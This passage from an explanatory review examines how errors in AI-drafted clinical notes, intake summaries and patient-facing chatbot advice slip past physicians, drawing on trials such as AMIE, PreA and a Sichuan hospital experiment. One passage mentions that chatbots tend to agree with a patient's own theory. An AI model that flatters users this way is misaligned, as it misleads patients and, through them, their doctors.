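Eight senior physicians then compared the edited pairs in 200 evaluations, again without knowing who had written each version. They rated the AI versions as more complete. They preferred the clinicians' version for freedom from invented or wrong statements in 52 evaluations and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. The preference for the clinicians' version was slight in 43 of the 52. The senior physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

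The residents changed less of the AI text and left more errors in it. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The study can't show that the drafts made the residents less careful, because nobody counted the errors before editing. If the AI versions started out with more errors, equally careful editing would have left more behind. A complete and readable draft also needs fewer changes, so lighter editing isn't clear evidence of less care.

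At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, during real visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that the physicians rated 356 of their own drafts and found an error with a risk of serious harm in 19 (5.3%). One draft listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with an error that risks serious harm.

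In a separate set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% entirely unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported fault, so the unedited notes may all have been sound. The variation between doctors is more worrying. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, and differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain all of that. The researchers hadn't linked the ratings to the edits, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were changing the notes that needed it.

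*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use AI scribes, argues that hospitals generally rely on physicians to catch the scribes' errors, while published studies mostly measure time saved and workload rather than how often physicians catch those errors.

### How close these tasks are to reading an intake summary

None of these experiments planted an error in an intake summary, and the tasks differ in ways that could make errors in a summary either easier or harder to catch. A doctor who sends a reply or signs a note takes responsibility for the wording, which is a reason to read it closely. Doctors read an intake summary for background and form an impression before seeing the patient, and often no one is required to confirm that the summary is correct. They may therefore check it less carefully than the physicians in the simulation checked their replies.

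Clinicians who read an intake summary also know less about the conversation behind it than the UC Davis physicians did. Those physicians had been present, so they could notice when an invented diagnosis conflicted with what they remembered. Ruth's doctor was not there for her intake chat. The NYU residents are a closer match because they were editing text about patients they knew only from the record, though a hospital record gives more to check against than a five-minute chat.

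After reading an intake summary, a doctor can still catch errors during the consultation, whereas a physician who sends a wrong reply may not hear from the patient again. The two-thirds miss rate is therefore best applied to the moment when the doctor finishes reading. How far it falls by the end of the visit depends on the doctor's questions, which a wrong summary also affects.

In the diagnostic trial in Pakistan, physicians received advice similar to the list of possible diagnoses that many intake tools attach, but they could compare the wrong advice with the correct facts of the case. When an intake tool records a patient's history incorrectly, its list of diagnoses matches the incorrect history, so the doctor can't detect the error by comparing the two.

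### Why errors get through

Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. In the simulation, 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors, as did half the recommendations in Pakistan. If doctors check less when errors are rarer, they will miss a larger share in a clinic, where errors are rarer than in either experiment. More accurate software would then lead doctors to check less, which would offset part of its benefit.

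The prediction is plausible, but neither experiment varied the error rate to test it. In van den Berge and colleagues' study, a run of correct suggestions did not make residents more likely to accept wrong ones, but the run was only four cases long.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

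| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the figures can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors. Experience gives partial protection at best, since very experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

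Another proposed cause is that language models write so well. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can convince clinicians its text is correct, and that busy people copy and paste without thinking about where an error may lead (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the effect of fluent language as a reasonable worry, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

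A study published in August 2026 comes closer. Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained a wrong diagnosis convincingly. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

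Good prose alone may not be the main problem for physicians, but those in this study deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when it came with a written explanation. Doctors who use intake software always see its output first. The physicians in this study could also look at the skin themselves, whereas a doctor reading an explanation built on a faulty history has nothing independent to compare it with.

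Time pressure is the most carefully measured cause, though the measurements come from images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test.

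In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI estimate and gave a wrong answer. In 29 others, the AI corrected an expert who had been wrong. The 7% is not a miss rate, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong without it. Some of the 38 answers might also have changed without AI, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number.

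This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it, but with so few cases that difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on anchoring is firmer because it uses all the assessments. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

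final estimate ≈ *a* × own estimate + *b* × AI estimate

Without the countdown, the weight on the expert's own estimate (*a*) was 0.57 and the weight on the AI's estimate (*b*) was 0.41. With the countdown, *a* was 0.50 and *b* was 0.48. For example, if an expert estimates 20% alone and then sees an AI estimate of 40%, the final answer is about 28% without the countdown and 29% with it, ignoring the model's small constant term. The AI estimate moves the expert's answer across the 25% threshold in both conditions, and the countdown adds about one percentage point. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, an increase that chance would not readily explain.

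The AI strongly influenced the experts even when they had unlimited time, and time pressure increased its influence somewhat. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this, since its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Giving doctors more time may reduce missed errors but is unlikely to eliminate them. Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown is a poor imitation of a clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

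The last explanation is that doctors can't easily check the text against its source. Some indirect evidence suggests that review works well under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably easier to catch than a fluent but false sentence, because they often make no sense in context. In the drafted-replies simulation, physicians had the patient's message available and still missed most of the errors, so having the source on the screen helps only if the doctor reads it with the right question in mind.

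Checking also takes time that clinics may not have. *For the record* reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that rate, Mass General Brigham physicians who see 40 to 50 patients a day would need between three and four hours to check their summaries. Intake summaries are shorter than visit notes, so checking them would take less time, but the estimate explains why doctors skim. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in its AI summaries to the original note. No experiment described here compared doctors who had a source with doctors who didn't, so it is unknown how much the lack of a source contributes to missed errors.

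### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In a London case, an error got through after a reviewer had already spotted it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have.

The mistake came from a summary in his GP record by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that processes documents arriving at the practice. The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, but didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

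Annie only suggests a summary and diagnostic codes, and a person must review each document before filing it. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, a member of staff noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation. The man thought the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him.

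Noble called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable when the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true. The reviewer made a mistake, but it did damage only because the false version was still there to save. A planted-error experiment that scored the saved text would have counted this reviewer as missing an error they had seen. Some of the misses in Biro and colleagues' simulation could have a similar explanation, though distracted clicks can hardly account for two-thirds of them.

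The error was also unusually easy to catch. An invented address should make any reader who gets that far doubt the record, and diabetes with heart disease is a surprising history for a man of that age. The same diagnoses would look ordinary in the record of a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, and the nurse might have had no reason to ask about them.

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice errors in AI-written notes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. In one case, the software had replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. But patients can only catch errors in text they see, and many intake tools send the summary straight to the clinician.

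## What trials of AI intake before real appointments show

Brodeur and colleagues ran the Boston study of Google's AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study had no comparison group, but a much larger trial in China did. In both studies, the patients had real complaints, and the clinicians who received the software's output then treated them.

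### A physician watching every chat

The Boston patients each had an urgent care appointment for a single complaint. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits in those months, and 100 patients completed a chat. Those 100 were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

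Each patient chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while one of seven internists watched the patient's screen over a video call. The internists had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw a danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm.

AMIE took the history, summarized it so the patient could correct it, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. When the chat ended, the supervising physician, who had watched it, spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct any errors. Research staff then sent the transcript, a summary and the diagnosis list to the clinician who would see the patient, always someone other than the supervising physician.

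Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. They did make remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, and they explained to another when to seek emergency care. With the third, they corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

A wrong surgery date could matter a good deal to a patient like Ruth, because recent surgery raises the risk of a clot. The supervisor corrected the date with the patient, but the protocol describes no step for correcting the document, so the mistake may still have reached the clinician. AMIE wrote its summary after the chat had finished, so the patient's recap and the live supervision, which covered the conversation, could miss an error introduced in the summary.

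The supervisors were mainly looking for harm, so their three remarks in 100 chats are not an error rate. A separate panel of physicians rated how well AMIE had taken each history. They gave unfavourable ratings for past illnesses in two of 98 cases, for family history in four and for medication in one. These are good results for the interview, though the raters could judge only what was in the transcript.

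The study also included few patients whose symptoms resembled Ruth's. One of the 98 had a problem classed as leg swelling or a clot in a leg vein, and three had chest pain or palpitations. Because staff had screened out emergencies, the study could not show how often AMIE would under-triage one.

### How often AMIE's list was right

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list.

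| Position of the final diagnosis | Patients (of 98) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Anywhere on the list | 88 | 90% |

These 88 cases include eight in which the list had a diagnosis very close to the final one but not an exact match. AMIE put another diagnosis first in 43 cases, and in 10 of those the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Halfway through the study, the researchers moved AMIE to a smaller, faster model because of delays, so the figures combine results from two versions.

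These percentages may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians had access to its list when they made their own diagnoses. If AMIE suggests a viral infection, the clinician agrees, and the patient recovers without tests, the chart records a viral infection and AMIE is counted as correct, even if the real cause was something else. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because the list influenced the charts or because easy cases need fewer tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

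The same problem affects the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians. Physicians who didn't know who had written each list judged the two equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. The clinicians had examined the patient and could read the medical record. Most had probably also read AMIE's list, so the two lists were not independent.

The 43 cases in which AMIE put the wrong diagnosis first are the most useful for studying how errors spread. If clinicians often wrote down the same wrong diagnosis, that would suggest anchoring, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report the clinicians' diagnoses separately for these cases. They did ask clinicians for their working diagnoses and whether they had read AMIE's material, so they could roughly compare those who had read it with those who hadn't, although the comparison would rest on very few patients.

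AMIE's stated confidence would not have helped a clinician pick out these cases. The researchers logged the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its diagnoses after each turn of the chat, and its confidence rose whether or not it ended up ranking the right diagnosis first.

### What the clinicians did with the material

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60 (27%), they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email each transcript. The true share may be higher, because a clinician who never opened the material had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

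A summary can neither help nor mislead a clinician who doesn't read it. In the formula for harmful propagation, not reading it acts as a crude barrier between the error and the decision. Brodeur and colleagues expect better integration with the record system to make delivery more efficient, but it would also remove that barrier, so more clinicians would see both the useful histories and the wrong ones.

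Clinicians who had read the material completed 44 surveys. In 25, they reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. In eight they reported that it definitely or probably had not, in ten they were undecided, and in one they gave no answer. So by the clinicians' own account, the output does affect their decisions. The figures don't show whether the changes were good, because a clinician would report a change whether the summary led them to ask an extra question or to skip an examination.

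These clinicians called the preparation helpful in 33 of the 44 surveys and somewhat unhelpful in four, and one clinician called it somewhat harmful. In 28 surveys they said they trusted the information, and in one they said they distrusted it. These ratings are weak evidence that the material was accurate, because in Biro and colleagues' simulation, most physicians who called AI drafts safe had just sent a patient a flawed one.

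In interviews, clinicians compared AMIE's output to the work of a third-year medical student. That is a good sign if they treat AMIE's work like a student's, since doctors normally repeat the important questions after a student takes a history. The supervising physicians rated AMIE higher, as roughly equal to a resident, and warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or anchor on its diagnoses.

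Live supervision on this scale is hard to imagine in routine care, because every chat takes up one physician's time to save some of another's. Other designs have a physician review the conversation afterwards. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study with Included Health, a US health care provider. Randomisation would provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

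### The PreA trial in two Chinese hospitals

The largest completed trial of AI intake took place in much busier clinics. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. PreA, built on a small OpenAI model, was meant to do some of the work a primary care doctor would have done.

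The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist as usual. They analysed 2,069 patients, about 690 in each group, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. Patients in the two PreA groups chatted with the software for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The report included evidence for and against each diagnosis, partly to reduce anchoring.

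Specialists read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers chose the phone so that nobody could paste the text into the clinical notes. In the usual-care group, the report contained only the patient's age and sex.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and 4 seconds on the control version. Even with the extra reading, PreA saved each specialist about 65 seconds per patient. Patients spent more than three times as long on the chat, so Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describes the gain as partly a shift of effort onto patients.

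Fifteen seconds is enough to read a main complaint and a few diagnoses but not to check a history, which the trial's procedure did not require the specialist to do. The consultation was also a minute shorter, leaving the patient less time to contradict the report. Tao and colleagues did not measure how that minute had previously been spent. If it had been spent on small talk or typing, little would be lost, but if the specialist had used it to ask the patient the same questions again, the trial removed one of the main chances to catch an intake error.

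Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the control reports. Basu points out that almost any structured report will seem more useful than one with only two facts. Patients also found communication easier with PreA (3.99 against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in. Basu considers consultation time, which came from platform and hospital records, the most reliable of the three main results.

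Help from a human assistant made no detectable difference to any of these results. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can work without staff, which is fair for consultation length and satisfaction. But the assistants were there to guide patients through the chat and offer technical support, so this comparison didn't test whether having a human check the report for errors would make intake safer.

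### A computer test for automation bias

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. They reasoned that if PreA had changed how specialists diagnosed and treated patients, the clinical notes should look different, so they compared notes for 576 patients who had used PreA with notes for 300 who had not. They used a language model to convert each note into numbers representing its content, then trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the rest.

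They scored the classifier with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Here a true positive is a PreA note that the classifier labels as one. A false positive is an ordinary note that it labels as a PreA note, and a false negative is a PreA note that it labels as ordinary. A perfect classifier scores 1.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.57, about what a coin toss would achieve. PreA patients supplied 66% of the notes. If the test notes had the same mix, labelling them by coin toss would find half of the PreA notes, and 66% of the PreA labels would be correct, for an F1 of about 0.57. Labelling every note as PreA would have scored 0.79.

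Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that clinicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. Basu disagrees, arguing that failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than a direct record of whether and how clinicians adopted, modified or rejected each of the model's diagnoses.

Basu's objection seems right, and the trial's design strengthens it. A classifier of this kind is good at detecting copied phrases and changes in style, but reading the report on a phone had already made copying difficult. A specialist could still adopt PreA's diagnosis and write it down in their usual words.

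Rare errors would also be hard to detect. Suppose that PreA suggested a wrong diagnosis to 10% of patients and that specialists accepted half of those suggestions. About 29 of the 576 notes, or 5%, would then contain a wrong diagnosis that came from PreA, a rate that would alarm any hospital. But these notes would be spread over 24 specialties and look like any other note with the same diagnosis, so a classifier would have almost no chance of finding a pattern in them.

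The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes and found no significant differences. But these counts can stay the same despite an error. If Ruth's doctor writes "heart failure" instead of "pulmonary embolism", the note still contains one diagnosis.

The specialists' answers to end-of-shift questionnaires suggest that PreA did influence them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said it was useful for clinical decisions. Of those 72, 63 named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, while 56 named the history. Useful suggestions presumably changed some decisions, even if they mostly confirmed what the specialists already thought, and the classifier didn't detect those changes either.

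### High agreement with the specialist's notes

Reviewers also compared PreA's reports with the notes that specialists wrote for the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, the histories in 65.8% and the recommended tests in 70.7%. They disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, the specialist had left that part of the note blank.

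When the report and the note could be compared, they agreed more than nine times out of ten. PreA may have been right that often, but the reviewers also defined agreement generously, counting any report that included an accepted alternative diagnosis. Every specialist in this comparison had also read the report first, so some of the agreement may come from specialists following it.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the usual-care patients chat with PreA too and hiding the reports from their specialists. If hidden reports matched the specialists' notes less often than visible ones did, the difference would be an estimate of how much PreA influenced the diagnosis. Harada and colleagues made much the same comparison for AI Monshin's list and found a 15-point difference.

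Reviewers rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.49. That comparison included the blank notes, which naturally scored badly. Basu adds that a busy specialist's note serves a different purpose from a structured report. A more complete report may still be wrong, and the trial had no independent diagnosis to check either document against. It also did not track repeat visits, delayed diagnoses or injuries to patients.

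Before the trial, Tao and colleagues trained a second version of PreA on recordings of 515 real primary care consultations. They tested it and the version later used in the trial on 300 simulated patients. The version trained on real consultations left out parts of the history that guidelines recommend. It offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. An intake tool trained on local conversations may therefore omit the same questions that local doctors omit.

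### A summary with and without a diagnosis

Neither study can separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the diagnosis list, because clinicians received both together. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered a trial in China that could separate them. Patients in specialty clinics answer questions on a tablet, and the researchers randomly assign each visit to one of three groups. In the first, the software writes a structured summary of the complaint, history and earlier tests. In the second, it also drafts the whole clinical note, including a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. The third group has the usual intake.

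The trial also measures what Basu found missing from PreA's trial. The researchers record whether the physician uses, edits or discards the draft, and they judge the physician's final diagnosis against an expert's. With both pieces of information, they could identify commission errors directly. Unlike PreA's report, the draft is ready to go into the patient's record, so a hurried physician can accept it without writing anything.

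The registry gives a planned end date of 3 April 2026. The entry, last updated in January, lists no results, and none appear to have been published since. Slow recruitment may be the reason. The researchers wanted about 150 visits and expected 5 to 15 eligible patients a week, so the trial would need 30 weeks at the slowest expected rate.

The results, once available, may reveal little about accuracy. With 50 visits in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the trial would reliably detect a fall in correct diagnoses from 80% to 55%, but would probably miss a fall from 80% to 70%. If the software is wrong in a fifth of cases, only about ten visits will show what physicians decide after seeing a wrong draft diagnosis. The records of edits could be more informative, since even a small trial can show whether physicians accept most drafts unchanged.

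Further work is at an early stage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Health Care* (2026), another field experiment, entered the same registry in April.

### Errors that nobody followed to a decision

Researchers have also tested chatbots that help patients prepare for an appointment, including in a hospital experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026). In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of Google's health app to a chatbot that guided them through preparation in set steps or to one with minimal instructions. Their analysis covered 802 people and 866 conversations.

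Three primary care physicians read 272 of the conversations alongside the software's summaries. They rated every step of the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of sessions with the structured chatbot and 50.6% with the basic one. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot and 57.0% of those who used the basic one felt prepared for their visit. The physicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated.

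Reading the conversation and the summary together is the right way to find missing facts and unsupported statements. But the reviewers gave scores on a five-point scale instead of counting errors, and they read only completed sessions, although patients broke off about 42% of the conversations. An intake tool that passes on an unfinished interview could leave out a great deal, and the ratings do not cover such cases. Tan and colleagues also did not study what the treating clinicians decided.

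None of the completed trials measured how often an intake error reached a clinical decision. The Boston team recorded changes in behaviour without linking them to errors, and the PreA team looked for a general shift in the notes. To count such errors, researchers would have to compare each summary with the chat, mark every mistake, and check whether the clinician's diagnosis, tests or treatment depended on it.

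Both teams already have much of the material. If intake errors changed 2% of decisions, as in the earlier invented example, the Boston study would contain about two such cases, too few to estimate the rate. The 576 PreA patients whose notes the researchers examined would include about 12, enough to place the rate between 1% and 4%, although some of these cases would be missed because of blank notes.

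A fair comparison with ordinary care would be harder because patients in PreA's usual-care group gave their history only to the specialist. To check the specialists' notes against a transcript, the researchers would have needed to record the consultations.

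## How a chatbot's advice reaches the physician through the patient

Suppose Ruth's clinic has no intake software. The evening before her appointment, she describes her breathlessness to a chatbot. She mentions her blood pressure tablets but forgets to mention the flight. The chatbot suggests that a weak heart is causing fluid to build up and advises her to ask about a heart scan. The next morning she tells her doctor, "I think it's fluid from my heart. Should I have a scan?" The request sounds reasonable, and the doctor has no summary or transcript to check and may never learn that the idea came from a chatbot.

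The chatbot may have agreed with a theory Ruth typed in, since language models tend to go along with patients' explanations. If so, her doctor hears Ruth's own guess, stated with more confidence than before.

The best evidence on this route comes from *Directional AI Advice*, a July 2026 working paper on an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China.

### A randomised offer at a Sichuan hospital

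The experiment ran for a month in mid-2025. The researchers first randomly assigned 179 physicians, 117 to an "exposed" group and 62 to an "unexposed" group. Each time a patient booked online with an exposed physician, the patient had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot. Patients of unexposed physicians never received one. The experiment produced 5,828 completed visits with the link, 5,838 visits to the same physicians without it, and 6,010 visits to unexposed physicians.

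Comparing patients of the same physician shows the effect of offering the link. Researchers can also compare patients without the link across the two groups of physicians to see whether exposed physicians began to treat everyone differently.

Unlike PreA, whose report the specialist read, this chatbot sent nothing to the physician. The physicians didn't know about the experiment. Consultations lasted about nine minutes. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Users were younger than non-users and more often male and employed. Four in five of their conversations were one message and one reply.

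### Warnings about drugs, encouragement for tests

Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. Patients rarely asked about particular treatments, but the chatbot often brought them up. Antibiotics appeared in 0.1% of patients' messages and 18.2% of the chatbot's replies. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it included a caution.

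| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Mentions with a caution | Mentions recommending it without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 3.3% | 94.5% |
| General medicines | 58.9% | 69.7% | 19.1% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% |

The labelling rules probably widened the gap. They counted a reply that listed tests and their purposes as recommending those tests, and a remark that a drug wasn't needed as a caution. But they can hardly account for a difference as large as that between 94.5% and 7.8%.

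Other chatbots also recommend tests more readily than medicines. The researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, which recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions and medicines without caution in 10% to 56%. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could bring a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. They also argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence wouldn't vary so much between models. The variation suggests that developers' choices matter, but it doesn't show that liability was the motive. Some caution about medicines is also ordinary good advice, such as warning people not to take antibiotics without seeing a doctor.

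### What changed in the consultation

Eighty-seven percent of visits ended with a prescription, and 23% included a diagnostic test. Sending patients a link to the chatbot lowered the prescription rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7 points. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 1.5 points from 13%, and prescribing of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points from 18%. Total spending didn't change detectably.

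These figures average over everyone who received the link, including the 83% who never used it. If an unused offer changes nothing, the whole effect comes from the users:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it

For prescriptions, 4.6 ÷ 0.17 is about 27 percentage points, and for tests, 2.7 ÷ 0.17 is about 16. The margins of error are wide, giving ranges of roughly 19 to 34 points for prescriptions and 7 to 25 for tests. Both estimates apply only to patients who would use a chatbot if a hospital offered one.

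The assumption that unused offers had no effect may not hold exactly, because the hospital also sent patients a separate message urging them to use the tool. That message could have led someone who ignored the link to prepare questions or open a different chatbot. If the messages lowered prescribing by one point among non-users, that would account for 0.8 of the 4.6 points, and the estimated effect on users would fall from 27 points to 22.

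The figures for traditional Chinese medicine are another reason for caution. The same division implies that prescribing of it fell by 13 points among users, but the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of replies. Those replies came from at most about 131 of the 956 conversations analysed, or 14%. Nearly every one of those conversations would have had to prevent a prescription, unless users also became warier of such remedies without a specific warning. Chance may have inflated the estimate, whose margin of error runs from about 5 to 21 points. The effects of the offer itself, 4.6 and 2.7 points, are more reliable because they don't depend on what non-users did.

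### Which physicians changed course

After the experiment, 171 of the physicians answered a questionnaire about their attitudes. Adding up the published estimates gives the effect of the offer for each group, in percentage points:

| Physician's view | Prescriptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finds patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful" | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| Finds it less helpful | −3.5 | +0.7 |
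| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow physicians' recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Agrees less strongly or disagrees | −6.8 | +4.6 |

Prescribing fell most, and testing rose most, among physicians who welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, as one would expect if patients passed on the advice in conversation. Prescribing still fell by about three points among physicians who emphasise their authority. *Directional AI Advice* describes the effects in this group as largely absent, which is too strong for prescribing. Physicians reported these attitudes after a month of seeing the patients, which may have influenced their answers.

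Antibiotic prescribing also fell more among physicians who had previously prescribed more antibiotics than their department's median (2.2 points) than among the rest (0.3 points). Patients' doubts may have mainly prevented optional prescriptions, though the records are not enough to confirm that.

Another possible explanation for the rise in testing is that physicians may have ordered tests to protect themselves against complaints when patients questioned them more, even though the patients hadn't asked for tests. The researchers consider this less likely because the rise came mostly from receptive physicians, but they can't rule it out.

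Patients without the link received much the same care whether or not their physician was in the exposed group. The differences between the two groups of physicians also disappeared once the experiment ended. So the physicians seem to have responded to individual patients without changing their general habits. But only 998 of the exposed physicians' 11,666 visits, about one in twelve, involved the chatbot. Physicians might well change their habits if most of their patients arrived with similar advice.

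Some of the effect may have stayed with the patients. When those who had been offered the chatbot returned between October and December, their visits were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but their prescribing rate was no longer lower.

### A slant is not necessarily an error

The experiment shows that a chatbot with a consistent slant can move clinical decisions in the same direction, even when the physician sees none of its output. It doesn't show that the slant caused the change, because no group used a chatbot with a different slant. Patients who had practised describing their symptoms might have needed fewer drugs whatever the chatbot advised. Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, listed prescriptions and diagnostic tools among the outcomes before the experiment began, but predicted no direction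 for either. The researchers matched the effects to the advice after the experiment.

The experiment also doesn't show whether care got better or worse. Doctors in China have long prescribed too many antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. Someone would have to review the cases against an independent diagnosis to tell them apart.

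The only short-term outcome in the records was whether patients returned to the hospital within two weeks. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return, from an average of 16%, but this difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant under a stricter calculation. The figure would also miss any patient who deteriorated and went to another hospital.

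The result shows how far a chatbot's advice can shift a doctor's decision when the patient passes it on, but not how often that advice is wrong. Ruth's mistaken idea about her heart could reach her doctor the same way as a warning about antibiotics, and her doctor might accept it more or less readily than the warning.

### How many patients consult a chatbot first

In the United States, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous month, 59% said they used it partly because they wanted to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 46% felt more confident talking to a provider as a result. In the same group,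 14% had skipped seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen, so no clinician could correct what the chatbot had told them.

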